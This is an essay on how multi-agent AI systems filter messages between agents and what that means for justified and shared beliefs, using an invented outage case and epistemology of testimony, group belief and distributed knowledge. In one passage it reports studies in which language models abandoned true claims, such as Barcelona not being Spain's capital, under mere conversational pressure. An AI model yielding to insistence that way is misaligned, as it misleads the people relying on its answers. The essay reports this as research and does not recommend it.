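# Justified shared beliefs in multi-agent AI systems that filter messages between agents

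## How AI agents pass filtered messages, and the terms needed to judge them

A multi-agent AI system divides one job among several agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop, with its own instructions, its own context (the text it can take into account at one time) and usually some tools, such as a search function or a database. The agents coordinate by sending messages, which rarely contain everything the sender has read. Any step that determines which part of one agent's material reaches another is a filter. Because of filters, a team can reach a confident answer that its members' combined evidence does not support.

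In an invented case, an online shop's checkout stops working at 14:05, and four agents investigate. All four get the same incident ticket, which records the time of the failure and that engineers installed a new software release at 14:00. One agent then reads the network logs, another the hardware sensors, and a third the software errors. The fourth, the writer, sees none of these records and writes the verdict from the other agents' reports.

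The network agent finds that a link through switch 7 has been losing a small share of its traffic since 13:57. The hardware agent finds that switch 7 has been running hot since 13:50. The software agent finds that every error is a timeout on calls to the payments database, which sits behind switch 7. Together, these findings suggest that the switch is causing the errors. Each is weak evidence alone, because links often lose traffic, hot switches usually keep working, and timeouts that start five minutes after a release suggest that the release caused them.

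However, the reports are short. The network agent mentions minor packet loss and no network outage. The hardware agent writes that all devices are running. The software agent gives an 80 per cent probability that the new release is the cause. The writer therefore blames the release, although everything it was told is true, except perhaps the software agent's estimate. The team's pooled evidence is everything its members know, whether or not they have communicated it, and here it favours the switch as the cause.

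Real agent teams do similar work. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes one at the company Westermo, where an orchestrating agent and specialised subagents trace the causes of failed overnight tests. Their final report gives the most likely cause with an uncalibrated confidence level, and lists unverified assumptions and missing information. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which concerns software for heavy vehicles, four or five analyst agents use different methods to examine one incident in parallel, but they all receive the same incident record and can query the code and logs. In the outage team, each agent has seen different information, so if one leaves out a fact, the others cannot supply it.

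### Four arrangements and where they filter

The outage team is a coordinator with workers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends this arrangement as the starting point for most uses in its guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026). The arrangement filters messages in both directions. According to the documentation for Anthropic's agent toolkit, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context and receives only the text of the task prompt from its parent. The subagent keeps whatever it looks up and returns only its final message, which the parent may condense further when it answers the user.

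Workers also don't see each other's findings. Anthropic notes that if a security subagent finds a flaw that matters to a colleague reviewing the architecture, the coordinator has to recognise the connection and pass the finding on. The software agent might well have dropped its 80 per cent figure if it had been told about the hot switch, but only the writer could have told it, and the writer hadn't been told either.

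In a sequential pipeline, each agent works on the previous agent's output, and messages are filtered at every handoff. In *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025), the first agent reads measurements from the failing system and names a cause, the second turns the cause into a repair plan, and the third assesses the plan's risks. If the first agent leaves a doubt out of its diagnosis, that doubt doesn't reach the third agent.

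Passing work to a successor in this way is called a handoff, and it doesn't have to involve filtering. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a toolkit in which the next agent sees the whole previous conversation by default, but a developer can add an input filter. One ready-made filter removes every tool call from the history, so the successor can read what its predecessor wrote about the logs but not the logs themselves.

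In debate, by contrast, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over some number of rounds, after which a vote or a judge may settle the matter. Each agent filters what it shares by putting forward what seems to help its case. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, distinguish research on debate from research on agents that hold different pieces of information. The distinction matters for the outage team because, in a debate about the release, the hardware agent would mention the hot switch only if it saw some use for it.

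In the fourth arrangement, shared memory, all agents read from and write to a common store, with no go-between. Information is filtered twice, once when an agent decides what to record and again when another decides what to look up. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the largest example so far, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers used a database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. In 28.7 hours, they reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic had used dozens of agents for the original computer-checked proof, published in September 2026. Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The effort succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared graph of theorem statements, which the agents used to decide what to prove next.

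Proofs are unusually well suited to shared memory. The agents stored the proof itself, which a program can check again, so a reader does not have to trust the author. By contrast, a note that all devices are running contains nothing a program can recheck.

### What filters do to a message

Filters in any arrangement also differ in what they do to the material. Six kinds recur, and any of them could have misled the writer.

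| Filter | What it does | How it could hide the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts material at a fixed length | The writer gets the first 500 lines of the network log, and the packet loss starts at line 900 |
| Summary | Rewords and condenses | Forty temperature readings become "all devices are running" |
| Verdict-only report | Gives a conclusion or probability without the evidence | "New release, 80 per cent" |
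| Selection of facts | Passes some facts on unchanged | The network agent forwards the three worst links, and the link through switch 7 ranks fourth |
| Choice of recipients | Sends a message to some agents and not others | The temperature warning goes to a maintenance queue that the writer does not read |
| Sender's discretion | Leaves it to each agent whether to report | The hardware agent thinks a hot switch too ordinary to mention |

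Truncation cuts a message without regard to its content. Chu and Shen's experiments used a harsher version that dropped any message over the length limit. A summary involves judgement, but the reader cannot tell whether "minor packet loss" means 0.1% or 4%. Selection avoids this problem. In one of Chu and Shen's set-ups, the agents picked facts by identifier and a relay copied out the values, so a sender could omit a fact but not distort it. With a verdict-only report, the receiver cannot even tell whether two agents' conclusions rest on the same observation.

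In some systems, a router delivers each message to the agents that have subscribed to its topic. Anthropic warns that if the router misclassifies or drops a message, the system fails silently, handling nothing but never crashing. In other systems, the agents choose who receives their messages. Ordinary subagents return a result to their caller, whereas members of what Anthropic calls agent teams message each other directly. These choices are hard to audit because when an agent decides not to report something, there is no message to inspect.

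### The case for filtering

Sending everything to every agent may avoid the problems of filtering on a small job, but it soon runs into limits. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that had to save its plan elsewhere because the system truncated its context past 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its subagents, which the article calls "intelligent filters", searched the web in parallel and sent back condensed findings. On an internal test, the multi-agent system outperformed a single agent running the lead's model by 90.2 per cent.

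It is hard to say how much of that gain came from filtering, because Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to using enough tokens. These systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while agents in general used about four times as many. At that rate, messages add real expense. They also add delay, since the lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish before continuing. More communication did not always help, as early versions of the agents distracted each other with excessive updates.

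A narrow channel can even make cooperation easier. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with a defined input and output, but have trouble when they treat each other as long-lived peers.

Then there is attention. Models tend to make more mistakes as their context fills, well before they reach its limit. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, cite tests in which eleven of thirteen models fell below half their short-context score at 32,000 tokens. Those models are old by now, and the decline varies by task, but the trade-off it creates is general enough to write down. Take a task of L steps, each of which adds k tokens to the context. Measure a step's unreliability by the negative logarithm of its chance of success, and let this rise by λ with every token of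 context. A handoff costs a fixed loss h and leaves the next agent a summary of s tokens. Handing over after every step then beats a single agent when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

A larger handoff penalty raises the threshold, and faster decay of attention lowers it. The paper's running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, with k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02. These values put the threshold at 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain of fresh agents does better on ledgers of 22 or more.

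Anchan and Sen chose those numbers for illustration, but they also used measurements from a real ledger task to predict a crossover at 10 steps for agents that each handle five steps. When they tested the divided system, it did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within nine percentage points of the prediction. They didn't test runs shorter than 20 steps, so the crossover itself is untested, and the result covers one task and one model.

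According to the formula, filtering helps only if attention decays. Without decay, λ would be zero, and a single agent with all the material would do at least as well on a task of any length. Sceptics of multi-agent systems reach the same conclusion from information theory, because a summary cannot contain more information about the task than the material it came from. Filtering helps in practice because real agents use long contexts badly or cannot fit all the material in.

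### Evidence, justification and testimony

A team may therefore have good reason to filter messages and still reach a bad verdict. Explaining what is wrong with the verdict requires some terms from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief.

Evidence for a claim is whatever bears on its truth, such as a log line, a sensor reading or a colleague's report. A belief is justified when it has adequate grounds, but it can still be false. Suppose switch 7 had been cool and its link clean, and the real cause had been an expired certificate that appeared in no record. The belief that the release was to blame would then have been justified but false.

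Further evidence can also take support away. Errors that begin just after a release count against the release, but they count for much less once it emerges that traffic loss on the same path began at 13:57, before the engineers installed anything. Philosophers use the term "defeater" for evidence that removes the support another piece of evidence gave to a belief. A defeater can itself be defeated. If the network clock was running eight minutes slow, the loss really began at 14:05, and the timing of the errors counts against the release again. A filter that drops a supporting fact tends to leave the receiver less sure than it should be. If the filter drops a defeater instead, the receiver is too sure and sees nothing out of place in the remaining evidence.

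The writer knows about the logs only through testimony, which it accepts because another agent reported it. Philosophers have long disagreed about what entitles a hearer to do this. On a view that goes back to David Hume, the hearer needs independent grounds for trusting the speaker, such as a good track record. Thomas Reid held that people may accept testimony unless they have a reason to doubt it. The outage team is a problem for both views. The hardware agent may have an excellent record of true statements, the writer has no particular reason to doubt it, and its statement that "All devices are running" is true. But the agent left something out, and a record of true statements doesn't show what an agent leaves out.

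An agent can have good grounds for a belief without holding the belief because of them. Suppose the writer does receive all the facts about switch 7, but blames the switch only because its instructions list hardware first among the usual causes. Its verdict does not rest on the facts, and it would have blamed the switch whatever the evidence. Epistemologists would say that the writer has propositional justification, because its evidence supports the claim, but lacks doxastic justification, because it does not believe the claim on the basis of that evidence. The writer's explanation may not reveal the difference, since a model can cite facts that played no part in its answer.

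Philosophers disagree about what makes grounds adequate, and two theories matter most here. Evidentialism holds that a belief is justified when the believer's evidence supports it. The writer had the ticket and three reports, which favour the release, so on this view the writer is justified. Whether the team as a whole is justified depends on whether we count only the evidence that reached the writer or everything in the four agents' contexts.

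Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified when it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that mostly yields true beliefs. Here the process includes every step from logs to verdict, including the filters, and we can test it by running the team on outages with known causes and counting how often it is right. But the result depends on how we define the process. Suppose the team is right about nine outages in ten overall but only about two in ten when hardware is at fault. Its verdict on the release then came from a reliable process if we count all outages, but an unreliable one if we count only hardware outages. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and they have no agreed way of choosing between the two descriptions. An evidentialist would add that a good average doesn't justify ignoring a temperature reading in the team's own files.

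Both theories were developed for a single person, but the outage team is four agents, one of which wrote a sentence blaming the release. Applying the theories to the team raises three questions. The first is whether the team believes anything beyond what its members write. If it does, the second is whether that belief is shared, since the hardware agent sent its report and stopped before the writer reached a verdict. The third is whether the belief is justified, since the agents that found facts against it never passed them on.

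## Whether AI agents and groups of them have beliefs

Konigsberg, in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, argues that agents built on language models have no beliefs. If this is right, the software agent only seems to report a belief when it gives an 80 per cent probability that the new release caused the outage. The team may have no beliefs either, since on most theories a group's beliefs are made up of its members' beliefs.

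### Konigsberg's argument

Konigsberg starts from Aumann's agreement theorem, which holds that rational people who begin with the same assumptions cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. A disagreement between such people therefore suggests that one of them has evidence the other lacks. Konigsberg argues from four premises that disagreements between language-model agents do not suggest this.

1. A belief is about the world, whereas a model's output is a sample from a probability distribution over text. A model that writes "The probability of rain tomorrow is 70%" has produced a likely continuation of its prompt. It hasn't assigned 0.7 to rain.
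2. A believer revises a belief when new evidence comes in. A model computes a fresh output from the text in its context, so when it "changes its mind" in a debate, only the input has changed.
3. A belief belongs to a subject, who has a stake in the matter and an outlook that more or less hangs together. A probability distribution has neither.
4. Disagreement is informative only between parties with different private information. Two copies of a model with the same prompt have the same information. Two different models differ in how they turn inputs into outputs, but neither has observed anything the other hasn't.

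He writes the contrast down as a pair of definitions. Two parties genuinely disagree about an event A when

P(A | Π₁(ω)) ≠ P(A | Π₂(ω))

where P is the prior they have in common, ω is the actual state of the world, and Π₁(ω) and Π₂(ω) are what each has observed of it. They "pseudo-disagree" about an input x when f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x), where f₁ and f₂ are the functions that produce their outputs. A single model pseudo-disagrees with itself when random sampling gives two different answers to one prompt. On this view, a clash between two agents is a fact about the agents and no evidence about the outage. Konigsberg does allow it some uses. Several samples are more likely than one to include the right answer, and a wide spread of answers suggests a hard or badly posed question.

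### Testing the premises

The first premise describes how a model produces text, and an equally low-level description of a brain wouldn't mention rain either. It matters whether the number 0.7 also predicts other things the same model does, such as which bets it accepts. If 0.7 were only a likely string, there would be little reason to expect it to.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on 500 cases in each of three settings: whether a patient should have a kidney test, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment will score higher. For every case, a model answered sixteen separate prompts, three asking how likely something was and thirteen asking for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all sixteen answers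 with one hidden number per case, z, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A higher z always makes "yes" more likely, and α and β fix the point at which the model switches. If a model had no settled view of a case, no single number would fit its answers.

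A single number, z, fitted the most capable models' answers well. When z was inferred from some of the answers, it put the rest in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time. A single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the full set of answers. Weaker models did much worse, and many required better odds when the same choice was described as a bet. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether z is "really" a belief, and they tested only questions with two possible answers. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a stated probability is only plausible-sounding text.

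Konigsberg accepts that models have internal states that track truth, but argues that this isn't enough for belief, since a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, had proposed a stricter test with four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the state has to affect what the model does. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied these criteria. When they pushed a model's internal activations along directions associated with truth, its later behaviour changed reliably, so the models do use these states, though the states were only moderately coherent.

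The second premise has more support. Running an agent doesn't normally change the model's weights, so anything the agent learns while running is in its context or its notes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used coin tosses to study the consequences. An observer who starts with no view about a coin and sees k heads in n tosses should expect heads next with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give 0.5, but new tosses should move the second estimate far less. The paper defines the weight of a belief as the number of new observations it is worth, so an estimate based on 64 tosses should have a weight of 64.

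The nine open-weight models in the study missed this by a wide margin. Their estimates had weights of 20 to 53 when they saw the 64 outcomes listed individually, and 9 to 151 when they saw a summary giving only the counts. With the summary, the largest model came no closer to 64 than the smallest. If a coin gave 32 heads in 64 tosses and then only 4 in the next 16, the estimated probability of heads should fall from 0.5 to about 0.45. It would fall to 0.34 if the first 64 tosses had a weight of 9, but only to 0.48 if they had a weight of 151. So an agent working from another agent's summary can state the right probability and still revise it far too much or far too little when new evidence arrives.

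Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that these models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and recover its weight each time from the text they re-read. This is close to Konigsberg's view. However, when the models first wrote the counts into the context in a reasoning step, the 64 tosses had the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. The answer followed the written count even when the count was wrong. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found something similar with guessing games and invented protein classes. Models generally broke Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, until they could reason and run code. With both, they came close to the correct probabilities even where no exact formula exists.

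Konigsberg could answer that an agent which recomputes its verdict from a longer context has still not revised anything. But if revision would have produced the same verdict, it is unclear what the missing step would add. He also exempts systems with external memory, which agent teams usually have, from his claim that models keep no lasting belief states.

A better objection is that models also change their answers for reasons other than evidence. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, put conversational pressure on eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. They offered no counter-evidence, only appeals to friendship or general doubts about whether a model can know anything. Some of the earlier models ended up agreeing that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. The later ones held out longer, but the researchers still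 found conversations in which these models gave up the tested claims. The researchers take this as evidence that the claims were not core beliefs, which a person keeps even when unable to answer a challenge. It doesn't show that the models believed nothing, since people also give up true beliefs under pressure. This matters for a team of agents because one may give in to another that merely insists.

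### Agents with different tool results

The fourth premise fits agent teams worst. Konigsberg's examples are copies of a model, or different models, that receive the same prompt. The agents in the outage team receive the same ticket but then call different tools, so the network agent has read that switch 7 was losing traffic at 13:57 and the software agent hasn't. Konigsberg counts information as private when it concerns the world and only one of the two agents has it, so the 13:57 reading is private.

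Suppose both agents run the same model f, one on the ticket plus the network logs (x₁) and the other on the ticket plus the software errors (x₂). A difference between f(x₁) and f(x₂) isn't pseudo-disagreement as Konigsberg defines it, because his definition is about outputs for a single input. Whether it's genuine disagreement depends on how closely f's responses to evidence match a rational observer's. To the extent that they match, the writer can infer from the difference that one agent has seen something the other hasn't, and can ask what it was.

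In practice, sampling noise will also affect the agents' estimates, and the effect can be large. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had happened to produce. The facts of the case never changed, so Konigsberg's description fits here. A developer can separate the effect of noise from that of the agents' different records by running each agent several times on its own records. If the software agent's estimates for the release all fall between 75 and 85 per cent and the network agent's between 20 and 35, the records explain the gap. If both agents' estimates range from 20 to 85, chance may explain it.

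The premise is too strong even for two different models given the same prompt. One model's training text might have included a manufacturer's bulletin about this type of switch failing when hot. Konigsberg would correctly class the resulting disagreement as a difference between functions, but the functions differ because somebody observed a fault and wrote it down, so the disagreement is relevant to the outage.

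### What it takes to believe something

The remaining premise is the third, that a belief needs a subject. The usual reply is functionalism, which holds that any state that plays the role of a belief is a belief. Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief*, describes that role as a disposition to assert a claim, draw inferences that presuppose it, and act on it. Suppose the software agent tells the writer that the release is to blame, infers that restoring the old version will stop the errors, and restores it. A functionalist would say that the agent believes the release is to blame. On this view, the thermometer has no belief because it does nothing with its reading.

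On the functional view, the believer is usually one running agent with its own context, not the model it may share with other agents. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment supports this. Probabilities an agent gave after the same reasoning that preceded its decision usually predicted that decision better than probabilities given after a different run of reasoning about the same case. Four agents running the same model can therefore hold four different beliefs about switch 7.

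Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues against attributing beliefs to models at all. Many philosophers think that belief is subject to a norm, for instance that one ought to believe only what is true. Some hold that such a norm is merely part of the concept of belief, and others that it places a real demand on the believer. She argues that on either view language models, given their structure, cannot have beliefs, so they could have them only if belief has no norms at all. She can accept Smolin and Wilder's results without giving up this conclusion, and no fact about how models work would force a functionalist to agree with her. Because they disagree about what belief is, further tests of agents are unlikely to settle the dispute.

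Engineers can avoid the dispute by stipulating what they mean by "belief". In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat belief as an engineering abstraction, a commitment grounded in evidence that a system stores, updates, looks up and allows to influence what it does. They say that this use is operational and not philosophical. Each belief is a record of its strength, its uncertainty, a trace of the evidence, the reliability of the source, and a score for how open it is to manipulation. The software agent's belief in this sense would be an entry with a strength of 0.8, linked to the timeouts. Such entries let a developer check how a belief changed, but a belief in this sense need not be well supported or be something an agent would say when asked.

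### When a group believes something

Even if each agent has beliefs, what the team believes is a separate question. On a summative view, a group believes a claim when all or most of its members do. In the outage team, the writer and the software agent blame the release. The network and hardware agents reported their findings but took no view of the release. Two out of four isn't most, so on this view the team has no belief about the cause, even though it issued a verdict.

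The main alternative is joint acceptance, developed by Margaret Gilbert and Raimo Tuomela, in which a group believes a claim when its members are jointly committed to holding it as a body, whatever they think in private. This account fits a jury better than a set of subagents that never learn the group's conclusion. A developer might try to create this commitment by instructing every agent to treat the writer's report as the team's position, but it is debatable whether obeying an instruction counts as committing oneself.

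Some philosophers think groups accept claims without believing them. Raul Hakli argues this, according to Simion, Carter and Kelp (2022) in *On Behalf of Knowledge-First Collective Epistemology*, because beliefs typically form automatically, whereas groups have to agree on their views. Simion, Carter and Kelp reply that people also reach some beliefs by careful deliberation, and that a group can know things it never agreed on. Their example is a ship's crew that knows the ship's speed and heading, although each sailor attends to one small task and nobody has considered what the speed and heading are. The outage team's information is also spread over several members, but the sailors' contributions combine to determine how the ship moves, while nothing the team does combines its findings about switch 7.

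Christian List and Philip Pettit apply a functional account of agency to the group itself. In List's formulation, summarised in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A team with a stored diagnosis, a goal of restoring the checkout and permission to change the software could meet this description. A voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma shows that the members needn't share the team's belief. Suppose the three investigating agents agree that the switch is to blame if it was faulty before 14:05 and the failed calls passed through it. They vote as follows.

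| Agent | Faulty before 14:05? | Calls passed through it? | Switch to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware | Yes | No | No |
| Software | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. The team could be consistent by deriving the conclusion from its votes on the two conditions. It would then conclude that the switch was at fault, although only one of the three agents believes this. The rule for combining votes, which a developer chose, therefore determines what the group believes.

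Jennifer Lackey thinks such accounts let a group's belief differ too much from its members' beliefs. If a tobacco company's directors could make the company believe that smoking is harmless just by accepting it together, the company wouldn't be lying when it said so. On her Group Agent Account, which Nagel (2023) quotes and examines in *New frontiers in epistemic evaluation*, a group believes a claim if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and the combined bases of their beliefs are not substantively incoherent. Operative members are those with a role in fixing what the group believes. If the writer is the outage team's only operative member, the team believes that the release is to blame. If all four agents are operative, the answer depends on whether two out of four is a significant percentage.

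The second clause excludes agreements whose bases contradict each other. Suppose two agents both conclude that restoring the old version of some software won't help, one because it thinks the new version never reached the servers, the other because it thinks the new version has already damaged the database. The team therefore leaves the software alone. On Lackey's account, the team doesn't believe that restoring the old version is useless. Nagel would instead say that it has an irrational belief. People also hold beliefs on contradictory grounds, and those beliefs still explain what they do. Nagel's option seems more useful for agent teams, because we can then criticise the team for its bad belief.

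Nagel also points out that the tobacco company could add uninformed directors to its board until the doubters were a small minority. Lackey's account would then credit the company with a sincere belief, though the company would be no less responsible. Agent teams can change in the same way without anyone planning it, because each handoff to an agent with a fresh context may replace a member who saw the contrary evidence with one who didn't.

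Her deeper doubt is about operative members. She says Google knows where she had dinner at a conference, because she searched for the restaurant and navigated there with its software. No human at Google has any belief about it, but the company treated her differently afterwards. A Starbucks employee served her coffee that morning, but she wouldn't say that Starbucks knows this, because nothing at the chain changed as a result. To address this, she considers counting algorithmic systems as members, but she is unsure whether ordinary ways of judging beliefs apply to them. The thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models* rejects a similar step for group understanding, arguing that models have no understanding of their own to contribute.

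Counting the four agents as members would deal with only part of the problem, because an account that looks only at members' beliefs would still leave out the rule that cuts the network log at 500 lines and the router that sends temperature warnings to a maintenance queue. Both help determine what the team concludes, though neither has any attitude toward the cause of the outage.

### The doubting board and the memory file

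Silva describes a board whose directors examine the evidence for a claim together and all come to believe it. Over the following days, each director privately begins to doubt the claim and eventually suspends belief, because the evidence was complicated and hard to remember without the charts. Each still thinks the others are convinced, so when acting for the board they all assert the claim, reason from it and act on it. Silva holds that the board still believes the claim, although no director does. He also thinks the belief is still justified, because the board formed it in response to its evidence.

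A shared memory file can produce much the same pattern. Suppose the file contains the line "Cause of outage: new release". Every later agent reads the line, repeats it in reports and plans around it, but any of them would blame the switch if a developer gave it the original records without the file. On a functional account, the team believes that the release is to blame. On a simple summative account, the answer is less obvious than it was for the board, because the directors have doubts of their own and set them aside, while an agent that has read the file may accept the line as testimony. In that case, every active member believes it. To find out whether the agents believe the line, a developer would have to ask them for their own estimates while the file is still in their contexts.

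The two cases also differ in how the belief began. Silva allows a group's present belief to rest on past evidence if, at some earlier time, enough operative members believed or were committed to the claim because of that evidence. The directors met this condition. The line in the file may have come from one agent that saw only an 80 per cent verdict, in which case the condition was never met. Repetition can hide this failure. Li, Wang and colleagues warn that agents may store an early error as an assumption and mistake it for corroboration when they encounter it again.

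An unread file raises the opposite problem. Alexander Bird imagines a case where everyone who knew a scientific result has died or forgotten it, and a researcher finds the paper in an index years later. He holds that the scientific community knew the result all along. By that standard, the outage team might know about the overheating while the warning sits unread in the maintenance queue, if the queue is part of the team. Simion and colleagues object that Bird makes group membership so easy that even the person who delivers the scientists' post would count. On the functional account, the warning doesn't affect what the team says or does, so the team doesn't believe it.

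### Replacing belief with the output the system acts on

A sceptic about all these beliefs can still ask whether a team's verdict is well founded by replacing "what the team believes" with "the output the system acts on". Which output that is depends on how the system uses its agents' reports. If a script restores the old version whenever the writer's report names the release, the output is only the name, because a caveat in the next paragraph doesn't affect what the script does. If two scripts act on two conflicting reports, there are two outputs to assess.

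Much of what matters about justification still applies if AI agents and groups of them have no beliefs. The pooled evidence still points to the switch, and the traffic loss at 13:57 still weakens the case against the release. Reliability can still be measured by counting correct outputs for known outages. Konigsberg's warning that agreement among similar models is weak confirmation also holds, because it rests on the models' common training. Simion and colleagues similarly seek accounts of knowledge and justification for human groups that stay neutral on whether groups have beliefs.

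The distinction between having good grounds and relying on them still applies to AI agents if relying is understood causally. A developer can add the temperature readings to the writer's context, or remove them, and see whether the verdict changes. A writer that blames the switch only because its instructions list hardware first will give the same verdict both times. The test shows whether the verdict depends on the readings, but not whether the writer understood why they mattered, which some philosophers would also require.

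If the agents have no beliefs, they can't have lied, because lying means asserting something one believes to be false. Calling the hardware agent irresponsible for leaving out the hot switch would require a separate argument that software can have duties. But one can still criticize the reporting rule for allowing the agent to leave out a reading relevant to the verdict, and the people who wrote the rule can be held responsible for it.

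## What it means for a belief to be shared

The hardware agent had stopped running by the time the writer blamed the release, so the two never shared that belief. But even when every member of a team holds a belief, they may not know that they agree, and some joint actions depend on their knowing it. Logicians therefore distinguish several ways a group can share a belief.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) contains the standard set of definitions for knowledge in networks of computers. Knowledge has to be true, but the definitions of individual, universal and common knowledge also work for belief. In the table, p is any claim and the team has n members.

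| Notion | Symbols | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| A member believes p | Bᵢp | Agent i believes p |
| Everyone believes p | Ep = B₁p ∧ B₂p ∧ … ∧ Bₙp | Each of the n members believes p |
| Common belief in p | Cp = Ep ∧ EEp ∧ EEEp ∧ … | Everyone believes p, everyone believes that everyone believes p, and so on without end |
| Distributed knowledge of p | Dp | p follows from everything the members know, taken together |

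Ep means only that each member believes p, but writing it as a single claim lets us ask whether the members also believe Ep. Suppose a coordinator tells each of the four agents, in a private prompt, that the release caused the outage, and they all accept it, so Ep is true. No agent knows that the others got the same prompt, so EEp may be false, and if it is, the agents have no common belief that p.

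Halpern and Moses illustrate the difference with a puzzle. Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks several times whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both children already knew that at least one of them was muddy, but before the announcement Alice didn't know that Bob knew it, because if her forehead were clean, he would see no mud. Now she can reason that if her forehead were clean, Bob would answer yes to the first question. He answers no, so she answers yes to the second. Bob reasons the same way and also answers yes. If the father had secretly told each child this instead, neither could have worked it out. Similarly, announcing a finding to all the agents at once can achieve more than sending each of them a private copy.

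The notions coincide if the members' knowledge is exactly what is in their shared memory. Language-model agents with a shared store don't usually meet this condition, because each agent looks up only some of the entries and has other material in its own context.

### Knowledge that no member has

Distributed knowledge is the weakest notion in the table and the closest to what the outage team had. Suppose the hardware agent has a reading of 84 °C from switch 7, so it knows that the switch is above 80 °C (p). The network agent has read in the manual that this model halves its speed above 80 °C, so it knows that if p is true, the switch has halved its speed (q). Since p and q can each be true or false, there are four possibilities.

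| Possibility | Hardware agent | Network agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and slowed | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Hot, not slowed | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Cool but slowed | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Cool, not slowed | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |

Only the first possibility is consistent with both agents' information, and q is true in it. So q is distributed knowledge, although the hardware agent doesn't know what heat does to the switch and the network agent doesn't know that the switch is hot. In general, a team has distributed knowledge of a claim if the claim is true in every possibility that no member can rule out.

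The hardware agent's report that all devices are running fits all four rows, so it doesn't help anyone learn q. If the hardware agent had sent the temperature to the network agent instead, the network agent would have known q and could have told the writer. Halpern and Moses call this kind of step fact discovery, and distinguish it from fact publication, which makes a fact common knowledge. Only the writer had to discover q for the outage team to reach a good verdict, and q didn't have to become common knowledge.

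Distributed knowledge is an idealisation, because it includes everything that follows from the members' combined information, whether or not any of them could work it out. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) compares twelve definitions, which differ in whether the members have to put what they know into words, how much they can share, whether they speak in turn, and whether one member or all of them must end up knowing the claim. The usual definition, which I used for the table, requires only that the members have the information between them, as if someone had merged their contexts. A stricter definition, which fits agents that exchange text more closely, counts only what follows from statements the members could make to one another.

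The order in which agents share statements can matter. According to *Learning What Others Know* (2021), one announcement can leave another agent unable to express something it could have expressed before, so the group may never learn everything it could have. Sharing a claim can also make it false. "The switch is hot and the writer doesn't know it" can be distributed knowledge, but it stops being true when somebody tells the writer. Galimullin and Kuijer therefore treat distributed knowledge as knowledge of how things were before the members shared anything. Their definitions don't limit the length of a statement, so a fact can count as distributed knowledge even if no 200-word report could convey it.

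### Why no number of confirmations is enough

Common knowledge matters when agents have to act at the same moment. Halpern and Moses explain this with the coordinated-attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals camped on separate hills will win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, he will lose. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. In this example, every message happens to arrive.

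1. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn, and B receives it. A doesn't know that it arrived, and B won't attack without it, so A waits for a confirmation.
2. B sends a confirmation, and A receives it. A now knows that B knows the plan. But B doesn't know that the confirmation arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it.
3. A confirms the confirmation. B is now satisfied on that point, but A doesn't know whether this latest message arrived.

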